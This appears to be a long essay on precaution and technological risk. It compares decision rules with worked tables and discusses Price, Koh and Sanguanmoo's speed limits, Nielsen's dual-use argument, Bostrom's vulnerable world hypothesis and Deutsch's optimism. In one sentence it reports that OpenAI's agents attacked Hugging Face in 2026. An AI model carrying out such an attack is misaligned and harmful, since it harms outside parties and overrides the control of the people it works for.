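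| | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | +100 | −1,000 |
| Delay and test | +80 | −10 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 |

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, the expected value is 89 for developing it now, 79.1 for delaying it and 0 for abandoning it. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected value falls to 45 for developing it now and 75.5 for delaying it. The best option changes from developing to delaying at about 2 per cent, so two people with the same values could disagree because one thinks the danger is slightly more likely.

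Maximin selects abandonment at any probability, because a worst score of 0 is better than −10. Another rule, minimax regret, selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off people are than if they had made the best choice. The maximum regret is 1,000 for developing, 100 for abandoning and 20 for delaying, so this rule selects delay.

Gardiner's conditions give a reason to delay rather than develop, provided that the danger is realistic, nobody can estimate its probability, and people don't much mind the 20 points they might lose by waiting. They don't support abandonment here, because the worst result of delaying is a nuisance rather than a disaster. Steel's test also leads to delay, because delaying and abandoning both avoid a catastrophe and delaying gives up less.

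Now suppose the tests miss one dangerous technology in five. At a 5 per cent chance of danger, delay still has the highest expected value, 65.6. But delay can now end in catastrophe, so only abandonment is sure to avoid it.

| Rule | Tests always work | Tests miss one danger in five |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 1% chance of danger | Develop | Develop |
| Expected value, 5% chance of danger | Delay | Delay |
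| Maximin | Abandon | Abandon |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Abandon |
| Gardiner's conditions | Delay, if 20 points matter little | Abandon, if 100 points matter little; otherwise no answer |
| Steel's test | Delay | Abandon, unless that could also be catastrophic |

Gardiner's conditions would favour giving up the technology if it were a new kind of toy, but they wouldn't apply if it might cure most major diseases, because people would care a great deal about losing it. All the rules that recommend abandonment also depend on the zeros in the table. If giving up the technology might leave people defenceless against a plague, abandonment would have a catastrophic worst case too.

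How much precaution seems justified also depends on how people feel about uncertainty. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons for attending to the worst case. Some people can't give the danger a definite probability, so they decide as though the odds were bad. Others know the odds but give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Sunstein's example of the second is that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. Neither attitude is obviously irrational, but neither requires people to consider only the worst case.

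### How unlikely must a disaster be before people can ignore it?

Huw Price's slogan *Big bang, low bar*, also the title of his essay, means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If they compare dangers by expected loss, a disaster ten times as bad deserves the same attention at a tenth of the probability.

Price describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers warned the night before the launch that cold weather might cause the rubber seals in its booster rockets to fail. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had been aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million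 flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept.

The comparison is crude partly because nobody knows what would correspond to a flight. If each year counted as a flight, the limit would allow about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per century, well below the ceiling on natural risk. If each new AI model counted as one, the total risk allowed would depend on how many models companies built.

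Price's slogan also affects the burden of proof. Emergency room doctors treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one would be worse. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price concludes that dismissing a possible extinction requires a far stronger case than investigating it.

Taken on its own, the slogan could justify almost any fear. If a 1 in 100,000 risk is acceptable for seven astronauts, keeping expected deaths the same would allow only about a 1 in 114 trillion risk of killing all 8 billion people. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero. Anyone able to imagine the end of the world could then demand attention for it, and the more extreme the imagined disaster, the more attention they could demand.

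Scholars who write about precaution try to prevent this by requiring that the danger be realistic. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate decisions, says everyone working on the subject seems to agree on this requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik would look for scientific arguments, such as a good explanation of how the harm would happen or a precedent for it. A danger can meet this standard even if it is very unlikely. Mirror bacteria meet it because biologists can explain step by step how they might escape immune defences.

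Far-fetched stories also tend to cancel out. Someone can imagine that a new telescope will attract hostile aliens, or that it will give the only warning of their arrival. Without evidence that one story is more likely, neither is a reason to build the telescope or to leave it unbuilt.

The response can also depend on how strong the evidence is. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat better evidence a public warning, and stronger evidence regulation. Price sets a low bar for taking a danger seriously, but he doesn't argue that every danger above it calls for a ban. Shutting down an industry costs far more than having a few researchers investigate a remote possibility, so a shutdown should need more justification. People can still disagree about which dangers are realistic, and much of the disagreement over superintelligence is about whether the danger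 is realistic.

### Should the burden fall on those who want restrictions?

The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. He thought precaution made people notice the dangers of new technology and forget the dangers of doing without it. His principle places great value on people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. Under the principle, they should rely on science rather than popular fears, treat natural risks as seriously as human-made ones, and count the benefits that a restriction would prevent.

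More's proactionary principle is closer to official precaution than its name suggests. In 2000 the European Commission published guidance on the precautionary principle, which Sunstein largely approves of. Under this guidance, governments should keep measures in proportion, examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, and remember that they can rarely reduce risk to zero. More could accept most of this. He mainly disagrees with the Wingspread Statement about who should bear the burden of proof.

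Applying the same standard of precaution to every technology seems unwise, because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. If a new phone overheats, the maker can recall it, so waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable. But if releasing mirror bacteria were the only way to prove conclusively that they are dangerous, the proof that More's rule requires would come too late. The Wingspread rule can also do harm, for instance if a crop that would prevent malnutrition is delayed until its makers have answered every doubt. The physicist David Deutsch goes further than More and claims that precaution itself favours innovation.

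### Why a speed limit can be better than a ban

People can settle disagreements about a new technology only by learning more about it, and they can learn some things only by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should account for this. In its model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The benefit or harm grows as the technology is scaled up, and once a company has scaled it up, nobody can scale it back.

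People learn about the technology as more of them use it, and also by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is too willing to take risks, because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm than society does. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how far the company's interests differ from everyone else's.

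A small invented example shows why speed matters. Suppose a new treatment could go to 100 million people. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is good, in which case each million users bring a benefit of 1 a year. Otherwise it causes lasting harm, and each million users bring a loss of 5 a year. The harm becomes clear after a year, but only if someone has used the treatment. These are the totals over two years:

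| Policy | Treatment is good | Treatment is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 million people at once | +200 | −1,000 | +80 |
| 1 million people, then 100 million if it is good | +101 | −10 | +89.9 |

Starting small is best for society. It gives up nearly a year of benefits but avoids almost all the possible harm, whereas a ban would prevent anyone from finding out whether the treatment works, which it probably does. A company that bore only half the harm would prefer to treat everybody at once, because that would be worth 130 to it, compared with 90.4 for starting small. A limit of 1 million people in the first year would prevent the company from doing this.

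Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a much more general result about a policy they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the scale of the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The company pays no tax or penalty while it stays below the cap. Society then does at least as well as it would under the regulator's direct control, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk, and no other policy can guarantee more.

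This is because a company may choose to go slower than the speed limit, usually because it has seen something worrying or wants to wait for news. If even a company that is too willing to take risks would rather hold back, society is better off when it does. If the technology can take only a limited number of levels, the speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through.

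The proof assumes the worst about what the company knows and wants, but not about what the technology might do. The regulator still assigns a probability to the technology being harmful and weighs the possible harm against the benefits, so this isn't maximin. The model also assumes that harm grows smoothly with scale, which would be false if the first superintelligence killed everyone. A small trial would then be no safer than a large one, and nobody would be left to learn from it. In that case the best cap could be zero, at least for a while, so a speed limit can include a temporary ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should enforce it.

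They also show that their result holds when waiting gives people time to develop protection, such as vaccines or better AI safety methods. This supports going slowly even if nobody expects to learn much from the delay.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 letter asking for a pause on AI now looks premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in a version dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Their argument about learning still has some force, and Amodei makes a similar one. But a precaution can be reasonable even if no disaster happens, just as it can be reasonable to insure a house that never burns down.

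### Which version do the advocates need?

The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, sorts precautionary principles by how much they require. Several of the advocates' public demands roughly match one of his versions.

| Stewart's version | What it requires | Closest demand |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation | Extinction statement, 2023 |
| Margin of safety | People keep the activity below the level where anyone has found or predicted harm | Pause on training beyond GPT-4, 2023 |
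| Best available technology | Developers use the best safeguards unless they show there is no appreciable risk | Asilomar, 1975 |
| Prohibition | Nobody goes ahead without showing that there is no appreciable risk | Mirror bacteria, 2024; superintelligence statement, 2025 |

Aiming to reduce existential risk commits advocates only to non-preclusion, the principle that uncertainty about a risk shouldn't rule out acting against it. So Bostrom and Ord can't wait for certainty before they act, but they have no reason to restrict a technology if doing so would raise the total risk. Neither needs the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein attacks, and both would reject it for much the same reason he does, which is that restrictions can create risks too.

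Some advocates ask for bans, but only on particular technologies, and they need arguments specific to those technologies. The case for banning mirror bacteria is good under Gardiner's conditions and Steel's test, because there is a plausible route to catastrophe and people would give up little. A ban on superintelligence is harder to justify as a precaution, because the lost benefits might be enormous and a worldwide system of enforcement could itself become dangerous. Its supporters have to show that the ban passes the same test they apply to AI.

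Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need a precautionary principle, because they think building superintelligence with present methods would likely lead to catastrophe. In the hypothetical choice with imperfect tests, abandoning the technology has the highest expected value once the chance of danger exceeds about 28 per cent. Anyone who accepts their estimate can therefore support a ban by weighing expected harms and benefits. Critics who reject the estimate should dispute it rather than accuse them of wanting a world without risk. The bill from Sanders and Casar is stricter than Stewart's strictest version of the principle, since developers could not lift the ban by showing that a system is safe. Amodei's tests and waiting periods are closer to an adaptive speed limit, and would work only if evidence of danger arrived while people could still stop.

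## Why would growing power make catastrophe easier to cause?

Waiting for evidence of danger is risky if technology changes faster than people can respond. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought nuclear weapons were already changing that fast. In *Can we survive technology?*, he feared that even a minor invention could decide a nuclear war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

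Von Neumann traced the problem to the size of the Earth. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industry could keep spreading over new territory, which relieved many of the tensions new technology caused. Machines got faster but human reactions and habits didn't, so people mostly used the extra speed to do things on a larger scale. By the 1940s they were running out of room. He expected existing countries would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

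In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that the more useful a technique could be, the more it might destabilise the world. In another passage, reproduced on the website organism.earth, he says that technologies and the sciences behind them are thoroughly intertwined. He thought that, in the long run, people could hold back a dangerous technology only by ending all technological progress.

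This is probably too strong. For example, scientists can study mirror-image molecules without making mirror bacteria. But better tools for making the molecules may also make the bacteria easier to build, so a ban on only the bacteria could become harder to maintain as research on the molecules advances.

Von Neumann hoped for "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" but offered no cure, saying only that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence. Those qualities may be enough when people can recover from their mistakes, but even a tiny chance of a fatal mistake at each decision adds up over a long sequence.

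### Why the same knowledge can help and harm

Nielsen explains why harmful and useful technologies, von Neumann's "lions" and "lambs", are hard to separate. Understanding how a process works is neither good nor bad in itself, and people who can control the process well enough to improve the results can often use the same control to make them worse. Some gene therapies, for example, use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Their designers need to know how viruses enter cells and avoid the immune system, and somebody who wanted to spread disease would need the same knowledge. Specialists call knowledge or tools that serve both purposes "dual use".

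Keeping dangerous knowledge out of AI models is difficult because people with legitimate purposes want it too. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained an AI model called Evo 2 on the genomes of many species but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model then performed very badly when people asked it for viruses that infect humans. Nielsen points out that gene therapy developers need models that cover such viruses, so they have a strong commercial reason to restore the missing knowledge.

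The same problem affects whole sciences. Quantum mechanics made modern semiconductors and much of molecular biology possible, but it also led to nuclear weapons. Nielsen finds it hard to see how people could have had the benefits without the weapons.

He acknowledges an important exception to his argument. A drug that is safe at one dose may be poisonous at a higher dose, but a nuclear bomb depends on a runaway chain reaction, which is a different kind of process and not a stronger version of something useful. For nuclear weapons he relies on the broader claim that deep understanding gives people more control over matter, which they can use well or badly. He says only evidence can settle whether such control does more good than harm in our universe.

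Some useful knowledge has hardly any harmful use. Knowing that handwashing prevents infection, for example, doesn't help anyone start an epidemic. Nielsen's argument applies best to general knowledge of how to change living things or matter, and less well to knowledge of how to avoid a particular harm.

### Nielsen's curves and "recipes for ruin"

Nielsen draws two curves to show how an ordinary person or small group can do both more good and more harm as people understand the world better. One curve rises as the possible good increases, and the other falls as the possible harm increases. If the harm curve keeps falling, it eventually crosses a line where a small group could cause a global catastrophe. Nielsen uses similar curves for technology in general in a later essay. He puts CFCs and climate change near the safe end of the harm curve, and nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics further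 along.

He calls the curves "heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models". They have no units and don't come from data, so they can't show whether or when anyone will reach the dangerous line.

Nielsen also mentions some apparent counterevidence. Over the past four centuries, technology has given individuals much more power, yet violence between people has fallen. He suggests that better institutions and greater cooperation may have more than offset the extra power. But a drop in the number of people who want to do harm may not be enough if many more people become able to do it. If people became a tenth as likely to attempt mass murder while a thousand times as many had the means, there would be a hundred times as many attempts.

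Nielsen calls the worst possibility a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive method that would let an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover one eventually if science continues under present institutions.

He uses the example of Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, to show how hard this is to rule out. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Bringing together two pieces of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, didn't sound like a way to destroy a city. The idea was plausible only to people who understood the new physics.

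Leahy's mistake shows that an expert can miss a danger, but not that an undiscovered recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen admits his own expectation rests largely on intuition, and that people trained in different subjects have different intuitions. He suspects economists are less worried than physicists and chemists because they have less feeling for what might be physically possible.

### When more people can do great harm

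So far the most destructive weapons have been too expensive for all but a few governments. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no group outside government is believed ever to have had one. This is largely because the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a bomb is hard to produce.

Falling costs can remove this kind of protection. Suppose a dangerous project costs $1 billion today, which few organisations other than governments can afford, and the cost halves every two years. After 20 years it would cost about $1 million, which many small companies and rich individuals could afford. Better instruments and software may also reduce the skill the project requires.

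Some groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the 1980s and 1990s, hoping to kill nearly everyone. It was well organised and well funded, and it injured thousands of people, but it got nowhere near its aim. Nielsen thinks developing such weapons is probably far easier now.

Suppose that n people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance every year of attempting one and succeeding. The chance of at least one success in a year is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n, which rises as n grows.

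| People able to do it | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The danger in this example grows only because more people have the means to cause a catastrophe, not because anyone becomes more violent. To keep the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent with a million capable people, each person's yearly chance of causing one would have to be about one in a billion.

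Bostrom makes the same point about any action that one person can take without the others' agreement. If each person has some independent chance of taking it, somebody in a large enough group almost certainly will. This applies to well-meaning people too. If many scientists can publish a dangerous discovery, one may misjudge the risk and publish it even though all the others would rather keep it secret.

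### Are these people independent and alike?

The calculation would overstate the yearly risk if people tended to act at the same time. Suppose that a million people have the means, but nobody uses them in nine years out of ten. In the tenth year, a crisis or fashion raises each person's chance of using them to 1 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000 a year, but the average yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 10 per cent, rather than nearly 100.

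Bunching attacks together is better than spreading them out if a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation, because most years are then safe. It may be worse if civilisation could survive a few attacks but not many, since about a hundred people would succeed in the bad year. Imitation could increase the total number of attacks as well as bunching them together. Bostrom thinks that after one person had destroyed a city, people everywhere would see it as something they could do.

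People also differ greatly in how likely they are to do harm. This variation hardly changes the calculation if the average stays the same, but the average may change as more people gain the means. The most determined groups may gain them first because they try hardest. If the first 1,000 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the next 999,000 each have only a 1 in 100 million chance, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent, far from a near certainty. On the other hand, the first people with access may be scientists vetted by their employers, in which case the newcomers could be more dangerous.

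The calculation therefore can't predict how large the risk will be. Nobody has good figures for how many people would try to kill millions of others if it were easy, because it never has been. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would try and that no punishment could deter them. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, but his one-in-a-million figure isn't based on a measurement. He compares them to malicious hackers, some of whom have cut off cities' services for ransom, and says that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons.

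Bostrom estimates that persuading half of these people to change their minds would reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next one would be. A single user might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of nearly four orders of magnitude. If every part of that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of attackers prevents a disaster only when the technology's destructiveness falls within one particular factor of two, which is about 8 per cent of the range.

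### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black ones. He attributes this to luck rather than care, and points out that inventions can't be undone.

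His main example of a black ball is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have used this idea to build a nuclear bomb from common materials. Szilard would have wanted to keep his discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop their research, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Someone else would eventually have made the same discovery anyway.

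Governments might have closed physics departments and tried to confiscate the materials. Even so, Bostrom thinks, extortionists, people seeking revenge and curious people would have destroyed many cities. The survivors might have had to live without electricity under constant surveillance. He calls this the optimistic version. In the other version, civilisation collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

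The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. It adds one condition, which is that the world remains in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone condemns.
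- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of 8 billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

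Devastation in this sense would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom sets the threshold this low because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in government, and many people would accept such changes to prevent disasters far less severe than extinction. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

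Bostrom acknowledges that the urn is a loose comparison, because inventors often have some idea of what they are looking for, one invention makes others possible, and many people search at once. A long run of safe draws is some evidence that black balls are rare, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of technology that nobody has tried yet.

### Four ways a technology could devastate civilisation

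An increase in the number of people able to cause a catastrophe is only one possible danger. Bostrom sorts technological vulnerabilities into four types and gives a hypothetical example of each.

| Type | Example | How the devastation happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and some of them want to |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon |
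| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts, and the harm adds up |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | People go ahead with something that seems worthwhile, but it has a hidden danger |

The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still count as Type 1. If five people with some training needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, that would be terrible, but most cities would probably survive. If a similar team could release a disease that killed billions, a single success would be enough, and Bostrom thinks the disaster would probably happen within a few years.

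Type 2a doesn't require anyone to be unusually violent. By the mid-1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union could strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because their submarines were so hard to find, so neither could expect to win by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each government would have feared that the other was about to strike, and might have attacked to avoid being destroyed, even with equally cautious leaders and equally powerful weapons.

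In Type 2b, nobody does much harm alone. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20°C. He also imagines a money-saving activity that would devastate civilisation if half the world took it up, and he thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt that many people.

The strangelets in Type 0 are hypothetical particles that might destroy the planet by converting ordinary matter into more strangelets. Physicists think the chance of an experiment causing this is negligible, but their calculations could be wrong, as those for Castle Bravo were. Bostrom counts an accident as Type 0 only if people would have gone ahead even without pressure from rivals. The first atomic bomb test might not qualify even if it had ignited the atmosphere. The American scientists might have postponed a test they thought had a 1 per cent chance of igniting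 the atmosphere if they hadn't feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

Growing power can be dangerous even if dangerous people never gain access to it. A technology that only two governments could afford might still make war between them much more likely.

### The proposed remedies and their dangers

Bostrom considers four general ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing human motives, making policing far more effective, and creating strong global governance.

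He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and a form of permanent stagnation, but he supports avoiding particularly dangerous research. For instance, he would discourage work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for making bombs easier to build. This approach works only if people recognise the danger in advance, and it only delays the danger if others will eventually make the same discovery.

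Changing motives might help when only a few governments decide whether to use a dangerous technology. If the nuclear powers trusted one another as much as Finland and Sweden do, their ability to strike first would be much less frightening. But changing motives would do little against a technology that a single person could use to kill billions, because persuading almost everyone not to use it would not be enough.

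Preventive policing means finding and stopping an attack before it happens. Bostrom's most extreme illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would have to wear a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software would check the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would investigate anything it flagged. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

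Such a system could reduce ordinary crime, but it could also help a dictator prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might even support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Policing inside each country wouldn't stop governments from attacking one another, and some governments might refuse to monitor their own citizens. Bostrom therefore thinks that full protection would also require global governance strong enough to disarm states or make them control dangerous activities. This could be an international institution or a single superpower able to impose its will. In either case, a bad government might become permanent because no other country would be left to offer an alternative.

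Bostrom warns that if the world turned out to need these powers, it might be too late to create them once an emergency had begun. A surveillance system might take many years to build, while the time between a dangerous discovery and its first use could be hours or days. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, so he doubts that governments would cooperate quickly once the next danger became clear. But the first government that wanted to misuse such a system would find it already built. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it, but says he doesn't know how well this would work.

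Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it, and he does not recommend the Panopticon, though readers sometimes think he does. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials and equipment.

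### Could the protector become the danger?

A world state could cause the kind of catastrophe Bostrom wants it to prevent. Governments have killed tens of millions of their own people through massacres, forced labour and famine. Under a world state, its victims would have no other country to escape to. Countries might also fight to keep their independence, possibly with nuclear weapons.

Even rulers who began with good intentions would need to stay in power to do their job, which would give them a reason to suppress opposition. They might block harmless inventions that could make other people rich or influential, which could eventually lead to permanent stagnation. They might also develop dangerous weapons for themselves. Bostrom mentions that a global authority could keep a nuclear arsenal in case any country tried to rebuild its own.

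Governments also don't always use their powers to solve problems. Many subsidise fossil fuels even though they could tax them, because groups that benefit from the subsidies resist losing them. A world government would face the same pressures, and its mistakes would affect everyone.

These objections are serious, but they don't show that a world state would be worse than letting anyone destroy a city. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a black ball this century, and the state would prevent nine disasters out of ten, lowering the risk by 9 percentage points. On this measure alone, the state would be worth having if it had a 5 per cent chance of becoming an equally terrible tyranny, but not if it had a 15 per cent chance. Nobody knows the chance of a black ball or of tyranny well enough to be confident about the answer. This uncertainty favours Bostrom's smaller steps, which may remove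 some of the danger without creating a power that nobody could resist.

The case for surveillance also depends partly on how Bostrom defines his terms. A disease that people could easily stop with vaccines wouldn't devastate civilisation by default, so it wouldn't be a black ball. Once he assumes that no such protection exists and that many people have the means to attack, something like surveillance follows almost automatically. It is harder to show that a real technology will meet both conditions. He allows that a period of vulnerability could end if people developed affordable protection.

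### How vulnerable is the world?

Nielsen thinks we should ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than simply whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, because the answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He believes that biological engineering now lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

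This framing allows for partial improvements in safety. Halving the number of people able to cause a disaster could be worthwhile even if the world remained vulnerable by Bostrom's definition. The framing also reduces the pressure to choose between doing nothing and watching everyone.

Nielsen's other reason is that a technology's danger depends on what already exists. A disease might be deadly in one population and harmless in another that is already immune. Long-range missiles would have been less threatening if an effective shield had come first. He thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The only protection against some of them, he thinks, might be to avoid the research that leads to them.

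He also rejects the idea that people will eventually invent everything they can. The number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never create most of them, so institutions can influence which ones appear. This weakens the idea that people are bound to empty the urn. But the argument is less reassuring about discoveries that several groups could make independently. For example, spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but Bostrom reports that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

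Knowledge of how nuclear weapons work has spread widely since 1945, but governments have kept fairly good control of the material needed to make them. That control works because the material is rare and difficult to produce. Similar controls would be much less useful against a weapon that people could make from things they already had.

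## Why would growing power make catastrophe easier to prevent?

Growing knowledge also gives people new ways to protect themselves. A government that can't stop people from buying common ingredients could still spot a new disease within days, mass-produce a vaccine and clean the air in public buildings. Some writers think such protections will grow at least as fast as the dangers, as long as nobody holds back the research that produces the protections.

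### Deutsch's case against caution

Deutsch, in *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), claims that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". His argument against caution runs roughly like this:

1. People can do anything the laws of physics allow, once they know how. If physics doesn't forbid curing a disease, there is a cure to find.
2. When people fail to prevent a harm, it is because they didn't know enough in time.
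3. Nobody can foresee all the problems ahead, because they depend partly on knowledge that nobody has yet.
4. People therefore need a general ability to respond to the unforeseen. Deutsch calls this wealth, meaning not money but "the repertoire of physical transformations that one is capable of causing".
5. New knowledge adds to this wealth, so a society that stops innovating stays exposed to everything it can't yet handle.

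Deutsch defines the precautionary principle as avoiding everything not known to be safe, and calls it blind pessimism. He argues that caution itself favours innovation. Past civilisations had too little wealth and knowledge for caution about new ideas to save them. Cautious people can't be certain that present knowledge is adequate either, so they should choose innovation, the policy that would always have helped in the past.

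This argument succeeds against a rule that bans everything not known to be safe, which Sunstein had already shown to be unworkable. But it doesn't follow that people should pursue every invention. A country could refuse to make mirror bacteria and spend the money on vaccines instead, and its knowledge would keep growing.

In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, Deutsch applies his argument to Bostrom's urn of inventions. He thinks drawing a white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge from one discovery can protect people against another. He considers fundamental science most important because it can help against dangers nobody has thought of. He adds that a few people might try to destroy civilisation, but far more could work on countermeasures.

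A technology's danger isn't fixed, because it depends on what protection people already have. But a new discovery can also make other discoveries catastrophic. The published genome of a deadly virus, for example, becomes more dangerous as machines for making DNA get cheaper.

Deutsch also appeals to history. Several other human species could make fire, and all died out. Earlier civilisations collapsed too, and he thinks a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved them. No civilisation has perished from too much scientific knowledge. But none before the twentieth century knew enough to destroy itself, so most of this record is no evidence about the present danger. Deutsch shouldn't rely on it heavily anyway, because he rejects the idea that people can infer the future from the past.

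### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached a similar conclusion by studying more ordinary risks. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with them once they appear. In his example, people are more likely to have a heart attack while jogging, but those who jog regularly have fewer heart attacks overall, so banning jogging would remove a visible hazard but leave people less healthy.

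Wildavsky thought people predict many dangers that never arrive and miss many that do. If they spend everything on defences against particular dangers, they have little left when something else happens. Money, knowledge and spare capacity are more useful because people can redirect them.

General preparations can prevent more damage than protection against specific disasters. Suppose that one of 50 equally likely and equally harmful disasters will happen. A government can afford either complete protection against five of them or general preparations that would halve the damage from any of them. The specific protection would prevent 10 per cent of the expected damage, and the general preparations would prevent 50 per cent.

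The answer changes if one of the disasters would kill everyone before help could arrive, because only specific protection, not general preparations, could stop it. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. But the worst dangers from new technology may be both hard to predict and impossible to recover from.

### When there is no time to learn

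Much depends on the words "in time" in Deutsch's second premise, as a very fast disease shows. If cases doubled every three days from a single patient and nothing slowed the spread, the disease would reach all 8 billion people in about 100 days. This is an extreme case, because real epidemics slow down as people stay at home or become immune. Scientists produced the first covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence, far faster than any earlier vaccine. Even a civilisation that halved that time would be too late for the disease in this example.

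Masks, air filters and a system for detecting new infections would help, but only if people already had them. Knowing how to make them is not enough if a disease spreads faster than people can make them.

Deutsch acknowledges that a defense might not be ready in time. An asteroid might approach from an unexpected direction, and the fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships needed to stop it might take more than a year to build. He concludes that people should develop such technology sooner, and thinks Sagan was wrong to oppose research into deflecting asteroids for fear that someone might misuse it. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on anticipation, because somebody has to imagine the asteroid and pay for the ships before it appears.

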